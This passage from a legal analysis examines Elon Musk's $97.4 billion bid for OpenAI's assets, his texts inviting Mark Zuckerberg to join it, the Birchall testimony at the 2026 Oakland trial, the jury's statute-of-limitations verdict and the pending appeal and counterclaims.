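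On 22 September, less than a month after the ruling, the court found that Musk's lawyers had "not been transparent in their handling of the document productions" and that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with his text messages. OpenAI (2026) quoted both findings in a brief in another lawsuit. The quoted passages concern his document production in general and do not mention the bid. Still, they suggest that a gap in the messages he produced about the bid may not mean that no such messages existed, and they weaken the argument that OpenAI could get what it needed from him.

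The bid also came up when Musk sought key planning documents about OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI tried to withhold them, partly because they could influence future takeover bids by him. A magistrate judge rejected that argument on 9 September, according to *OpenAI Can't Keep For-Profit Shift Docs From Musk* (Koenig, 2025). The argument is a little awkward for a company that had called his only offer a sham, because planning documents are most obviously useful to someone who wants to buy. OpenAI could answer that someone making a fake offer could also use them to work out which price would cause the most trouble.

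### The messages of 3 February 2025

The exchange between Musk and Zuckerberg became public in March 2026, shortly before the trial. Musk had asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude all evidence about xAI's business, its chatbot Grok and the bid as irrelevant and unduly prejudicial. She refused most of that request on 25 March in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She wrote that Musk's "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue", though she would not allow a "mini-trial" about xAI. She rejected his grounds for excluding the fourteen exhibits attached to his motion. In a footnote, she also denied most of the parties' requests to keep pretrial material sealed.

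Within a week, reporters were quoting the texts. Zuckerberg wrote first, at 10:04 p.m. Pacific time on 3 February 2025, according to Briefly's *Musk pitched Zuckerberg on his unsolicited bid for OpenAI's IP*, a summary of a Business Insider report. He said that DOGE, the government cost-cutting project Musk was then running, seemed to be making progress, and that he had his teams on alert to take down content that threatened Musk's staff or exposed their personal details. He also offered further help.

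Musk raised the subject of OpenAI. He put a heart on the message and asked whether Zuckerberg was "open to the idea of bidding on the OpenAI IP [intellectual property]" with him "and some others" (Rogelberg, 2026, *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*). Zuckerberg replied, "Want to discuss live?" Musk liked that message and wrote that he would "call in the morning". It is unclear whether he did. Zuckerberg's reply shows that he was interested enough to take a call, but he neither accepted nor refused in writing.

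The texts show that Musk was already recruiting bidders the night before the injunction hearing on 4 February, so it is unlikely that he made the bid because the hearing had gone badly. They also make the conflict between his offer and his motion starker, since he was looking for partners to buy OpenAI's technology hours before his lawyers argued for the injunction. In the reported exchange, he did not describe the purchase as a fallback in case he lost.

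In his text, Musk invited Zuckerberg to bid with him, whereas OpenAI, paraphrasing Musk's sworn answer, had described talks about "potential financing arrangements or investments", which might mean a loan or a passive stake. He also mentioned only the intellectual property, while in the letter of intent a week later the consortium offered to buy all the nonprofit's assets. The wording of a late-night text may not be legally precise, but a competitor would have an obvious use for the technology, and Musk did not mention the charity or its mission in the reported messages.

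Musk's lawyers had tried to keep his exchanges with Zuckerberg out of the trial. In a filing that Rogelberg quoted, they called his communications with prominent people "tangential and prejudicial" and said that OpenAI wanted to "stoke negative sentiments" about his association with Zuckerberg. They said the exchanges on OpenAI's exhibit list were about his political activity and "this lawsuit". The objection is reasonable for the DOGE messages, which have little to do with a charitable trust and might well annoy a juror, but much weaker for a proposal to buy property at the centre of the case.

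### A partner with money, or a rival

The approach to Zuckerberg is some evidence that Musk wanted to buy OpenAI. Someone planning a fake offer doesn't need a partner who can pay, and Musk asked in a private text that brought him no publicity. Zuckerberg also made sense as a partner because he controlled a company that was spending heavily on AI and could have paid a substantial share of the $97 billion.

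The approach to Zuckerberg is not conclusive evidence that the bid was genuine, because a famous name is useful to a sham bidder too. An offer from Musk and Zuckerberg would have alarmed OpenAI's investors far more than one from Musk and several investment firms. The approach also came very late, with Musk still asking whether Zuckerberg was "open to the idea" one week before his lawyer sent a letter naming a price to the nearest $25 million. That timing fits OpenAI's account of a hurried bid without settled financing, though rich people sometimes put large deals together in a hurry.

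Press comment on the approach went further than the documents. Metz and Wagner wrote that it "could undercut" Musk's claim that Altman's partnership with Microsoft had betrayed the charity's mission. That is a fair inference because Musk had proposed to share OpenAI's technology with another giant company, but his claim could be sound even if he is inconsistent. Amelia Martella, who runs Fordham University's Corporate Law Center, told Fortune that Musk was "probably looking to control all of the successful AI companies" and had "a mixed motive for sure". She was giving an outsider's opinion in August 2025, seven months before the texts came out.

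The evidence was more promising for OpenAI as proof of harm to competition, which its April pleading had barely supported. If two of OpenAI's main competitors bought its technology together, they could remove a rival from the market, a much more serious threat than a four-day offer from one of them. But Meta did not join the bid, and antitrust law's ban on agreements between competitors does not cover an unaccepted invitation. OpenAI would have had to argue that the invitation was at least an "incipient violation", the looser standard it had invoked under the Unfair Competition Law.

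That argument would also make it harder for OpenAI to maintain that Musk had deceived the public about wanting to buy the company. A joint purchase threatens competition only if the buyers mean to go through with it, so in relying on the texts OpenAI would be arguing that Musk was seriously trying to take over a competitor with another competitor's help.

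## The bid at the 2026 trial and what followed

Musk's lawsuit had shrunk considerably by the time jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. OpenAI had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when no important facts are in dispute, but Gonzalez Rogers refused in January. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she thought the evidence unclear but let Musk try to prove that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit. Law360 reported that she also let him pursue his claim that OpenAI had duped him into giving the money, but trimmed some of his claims against Microsoft. Musk then dropped the fraud claims in the last days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

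The remaining claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that someone has gained unfairly at another's expense and should give the gain back. Microsoft faced a claim that it had helped with the breach. Without the fraud claims, the case was less about what OpenAI's founders had told Musk and more about what they had done with a charity's assets. If anything, that made Musk's own offer to buy those assets more relevant.

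Shortly before the trial, the judge split it into two phases, although she had earlier indicated that she would not (Daily Journal, *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*). An advisory jury would first consider whether the defendants were liable. If they were, the judge alone would decide on the remedies. The jury's verdict would not bind her, but Local News Matters reported that she expected to follow it. At a hearing on 17 April, she questioned whether she had the authority to grant the remedies Musk wanted, and criticised both sides for their "constantly shifting" positions (Atkins, 2026, *'Constantly Shifting'*).

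OpenAI's counterclaims over the bid were not part of this trial. In August 2025, PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed* reported that both sides' claims were heading for a spring trial, while *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk* correctly presumed that OpenAI's would come afterwards. According to Piedmont Exedra, the jury's task in the liability phase was to decide Musk's claims. OpenAI had not withdrawn its counterclaims, but the nine jurors would not decide whether the bid was a sham.

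### Opening the door

Gonzalez Rogers had not excluded the bid in *Pretrial Order No. 2*, so it could still come up as evidence about Musk. She did not rule separately on how extensively the lawyers could discuss it.

Musk's lawyers therefore had to be careful not to "open the door". A judge may keep evidence from a jury because it is unfair to one side or would take too long to explain. If the side that benefits from the exclusion then raises the subject, the other side can ask to introduce the excluded evidence so that the jurors hear both sides. Gonzalez Rogers had written this rule into her order and told the lawyers to make any such request away from the jury.

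The rule was especially risky for Musk because the judge, at his request, had barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling the jurors what the California and Delaware attorneys general had decided. Neither attorney general had objected to the restructuring, but OpenAI could say only that it had negotiated with them. If Musk's side told the jurors that an attorney general had needed to know about his bid, OpenAI would have a fair argument for telling them what the attorneys general had decided.

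### The session of 30 April

On Thursday 30 April, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, finished cross-examining Musk. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he got Musk to confirm that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI are for-profit businesses, and that xAI had not open-sourced its latest models. Savitt then brought up the February 2025 proposal by Musk and several for-profit investors to buy OpenAI's assets, implying that Musk would have run them for profit too.

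Savitt also asked why Musk had never formed a nonprofit to pursue artificial general intelligence, if nonprofit ownership mattered so much. "I did. I created OpenAI," Musk said, and added, "Why would I create another one?" The Mendocino Voice called this his best moment of the cross-examination. The answer is a good one about 2015, but it doesn't explain why he wanted to move the charity's assets to xAI and a group of investment firms ten years later.

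During the cross-examination, Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document. A lawyer who doesn't object when the other side offers evidence usually loses the right to object to it later. By not objecting, Musk's lawyers inadvertently opened the door to "wide-ranging and potentially damaging evidence" about the bid, according to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026).

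Musk's lawyers then raised the bid themselves while questioning the next witness, Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money and is chief executive of Neuralink. The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman* gives the fullest account of what followed, though its reporter admitted to understanding only about half of it. Near the end of dull testimony, a colleague passed a note to the lawyer questioning Birchall. The lawyer then asked Birchall whether he was familiar with xAI's bid for OpenAI's assets.

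Birchall said that a lawyer working with Musk's side had asked California's attorney general to make sure the nonprofit got proper value. As he understood it, Altman was negotiating for both the nonprofit and the for-profit, and trying to discount the nonprofit's assets. "We made that bid in an attempt to properly account for the value," he said, and to create "a market bid" that the attorney general would have to consider.

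OpenAI's lawyers objected, and the judge struck the answer for lack of foundation, meaning Musk's side had not shown how Birchall knew any of this. His lawyer went through it again in smaller steps and got him to repeat that "Sam Altman was on both sides of the table". On cross-examination, Bradley Wilson, for OpenAI, asked how much of this Birchall had learned from anyone other than lawyers. Birchall said he would have a hard time untangling that. Wilson moved to strike all of Birchall's testimony about the bid, on grounds he did not want to discuss in front of the jury, and the judge sent the jurors home early.

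She then questioned Birchall herself. He said he did not remember discussing the bid with Musk, Shivon Zilis or any other principal in Musk's organisation. He had phoned the other investors to ask whether they wanted to join, but the only figure he mentioned was the total, and the lawyers then took over. He testified that he got the $97.4 billion figure from the legal team, not from Musk, and did not remember who had chosen it. He could not recall anyone but Toberoff producing an analysis behind it, and he had not known that Toberoff also represented some of the other bidders.

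The judge said she was struggling to see how he could have helped raise such a sum and have "no recollections even in a general sense". When he explained that Musk's side had longstanding relationships with the investors, she replied, "You must have been very convincing. You're not very convincing today." At one point she told Musk's lawyers to stop coaching him.

She also asked whether a lawyer had told him that the bid was part of the litigation. He said no, it was strictly a business deal. That answer was awkward for Musk's lawyers because one of them, Steven Molo, had repeatedly objected to questions about the bid in a sworn pretrial deposition, claiming that the communications were privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects requests for legal advice, and a business deal does not become privileged because lawyers worked on it. A party also normally cannot use privilege to block questions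 about a subject and then present its own version of that subject at trial.

The judge finally asked who was behind the note. The lawyer who had passed it said a junior lawyer had written it. After a silence, Toberoff stood and took responsibility, saying, "I thought it was appropriate." The judge replied that it sounded like he had wanted "to open the door."

The Verge attributed the trouble to the question about the bid, while Atkins attributed it to the missed objection earlier in the day. The accounts are compatible, because the missed objection made it easier for OpenAI to use the bid against Musk, and the question to Birchall was meant to give the jury an innocent explanation. But that explanation depended on the attorney general, a valuation and advice from lawyers, three subjects that Musk's side had good reason to avoid.

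### The ruling of 1 May and what the jury kept

The next day, with the jury absent, Gonzalez Rogers said she would strike Birchall's testimony about the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it (Swift, 2026, *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck*). That reason is a little broad, since he had called investors himself. But when he told the jury why the consortium made the bid, he was mostly repeating what lawyers had told him.

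*Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge called the testimony a "waste of time" and told Toberoff that he "shouldn't throw young lawyers under the bus" by being slow to admit his part in it. By striking the testimony, she also removed the main reason to reopen discovery mid-trial.

The ruling left the jurors with Musk's testimony, under questioning by Savitt, that he and a group of for-profit investors had tried to buy the charity's assets. They had to disregard Birchall's explanation that the bid was meant to get the charity a fair price. Toberoff's question therefore did not help Musk with the jury, and it showed OpenAI's lawyers what Birchall would say if they ever questioned him for the counterclaims.

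### Birchall's account and the sham allegation

OpenAI had alleged that the bid was an attempt to artificially raise the floor for valuing the nonprofit's assets. Birchall agreed that the bid was meant to affect the valuation by influencing the attorney general's view of the price, but said the aim was to get the value right.

The bid's tactical purpose does not make it a sham. Someone who suspects that trustees are about to sell a building cheaply to a friend may offer more for it, partly to expose the low price and partly because he would be glad to own it. His offer is both tactical and sincere. It is a sham if he would back out once the trustees accepted. Birchall's stated purpose required a genuine offer, because a price that nobody is willing to pay is not a market price and would only have misled the attorney general.

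Birchall's answers mostly help OpenAI on the question of whether the consortium would have gone through with the purchase. He knew of no bidder with documents from inside OpenAI and could not name anyone outside the legal team who had worked on the price. This supports OpenAI's complaint that the buyers had never seen the projections on which they said they had based the price. It does not support OpenAI's theory that the number came from a science fiction novel, since a lawyer may have had a serious reason for choosing it. Still, it is odd that the man who manages the lead bidder's money did not know how the consortium arrived at a $97 billion price.

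Birchall's answers on financing are similar. If he discussed no figure except the total, he did not ask each investor how much it would contribute, which is the first thing someone raising $97 billion needs to know. That fits with Ron Baron's statement on television that he had committed only $5 million. The lawyers may have settled the contributions later, and Musk may have planned to cover most of the price himself, but one would expect Birchall to know about that too.

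Birchall's failure to remember talking to Musk about the bid is harder to interpret. Musk was certainly involved, since he had invited Mark Zuckerberg to join a week before the offer. Either Musk dealt with the lawyers directly or Birchall had forgotten memorable conversations. The judge evidently found it hard to believe that he didn't remember, but that doesn't prove what he may have left out.

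Birchall's testimony suggests that Toberoff knew the most about the bid. Toberoff signed the offer, represented several of the bidders and, as far as Birchall knew, produced whatever analysis lay behind the price. He was also Musk's lawyer in the lawsuit, so OpenAI would have trouble questioning him. Much of what he knew might be privileged, and courts are reluctant to let one side call the other side's lawyer as a witness.

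Birchall's answers also affect a defence that Musk tried in 2025, when his lawyers argued that the law protected the bid as part of his petitions to officials and his litigation. Birchall's earlier statement that the bid was meant for the attorney general's consideration supports that argument, but his statement that it was strictly a business deal undercuts it, so Musk's side will find it difficult to rely on both.

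### The verdict

On 18 May the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury took less than two hours, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it and, according to The American Bazaar, that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

Musk filed his federal case on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant that November. OpenAI and Microsoft argued that he had missed the deadline for suing, set by the statute of limitations, because the harm he alleged had happened too long before. The cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. Microsoft's lawyer showed the jury a September 2020 post in which Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially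 captured by Microsoft". Musk testified that Altman had reassured him afterwards.

The consortium made its bid in February 2025, six months after Musk filed the case and well over two years after the latest of these dates. The bid could not change his deadline for suing, whether he meant to buy OpenAI or disrupt it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reproduced the verdict form, which shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, so they did not have to consider whether Musk's offer contradicted his claim that it had.

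At most, the bid may have influenced the jurors indirectly. Musk's answer on timing depended partly on his claim that Altman had reassured him, and jurors who thought Musk a hypocrite about nonprofits might have been less inclined to believe it. But the 2020 post was much more direct evidence on the question they had to decide, and nothing in the verdict suggests that they needed the bid to decide it.

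The verdict also cut short the hearing on remedies, where the $97.4 billion figure might have been most useful. Musk wanted the defendants to give up $134 billion in gains, and the hearing was already under way when the jury returned. Local News Matters reported that it would not continue. The judge therefore never had to decide what the charity's assets were worth, or whether the consortium's offer indicated their value.

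### Appeal, antitrust and the counterclaims

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him complaining that the judge and jury "never actually ruled on the merits of the case". He is right that they did not decide whether OpenAI wronged the charity, but the jury found that he had sued too late, which is a complete defence.

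Musk's lawsuit was not quite over in the trial court either. The judge had set aside his antitrust claims for a possible later phase, and by 26 May his lawyers were preparing for both that phase and the appeal, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). On the day of the verdict, Swift had commented that three weeks of testimony about fierce competition in AI would not make those claims any easier to prove.

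The same testimony is a problem for OpenAI's claim that the bid was unfair competition. Witnesses had just described the market as intensely competitive, which makes it harder to argue that a four-day offer threatened competition.

The unfinished claims could also delay an appeal. In federal court, a party usually cannot appeal until the judge has resolved every claim, including counterclaims, unless she enters a separate final judgment on some of them. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether Gonzalez Rogers has done that or how far an appeal has progressed. If the Ninth Circuit overturned the finding on timing, a court would have to consider the charitable trust claim itself, and OpenAI could again use the bid as evidence against Musk.

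OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending after the verdict. Musk filed his answer, in which a party admits or denies each allegation and lists its defences, a year after losing his motion to dismiss them. The normal deadline is two weeks, so the delay suggests that the counterclaims had been on hold while the court dealt with his case. No trial date or ruling on whether the bid was a sham is publicly known. OpenAI has less need of the counterclaims now that it has defeated Musk's main case, and it might settle or drop them. If it continues, it can renew its request for Meta's documents and question Birchall properly about who was going to pay.
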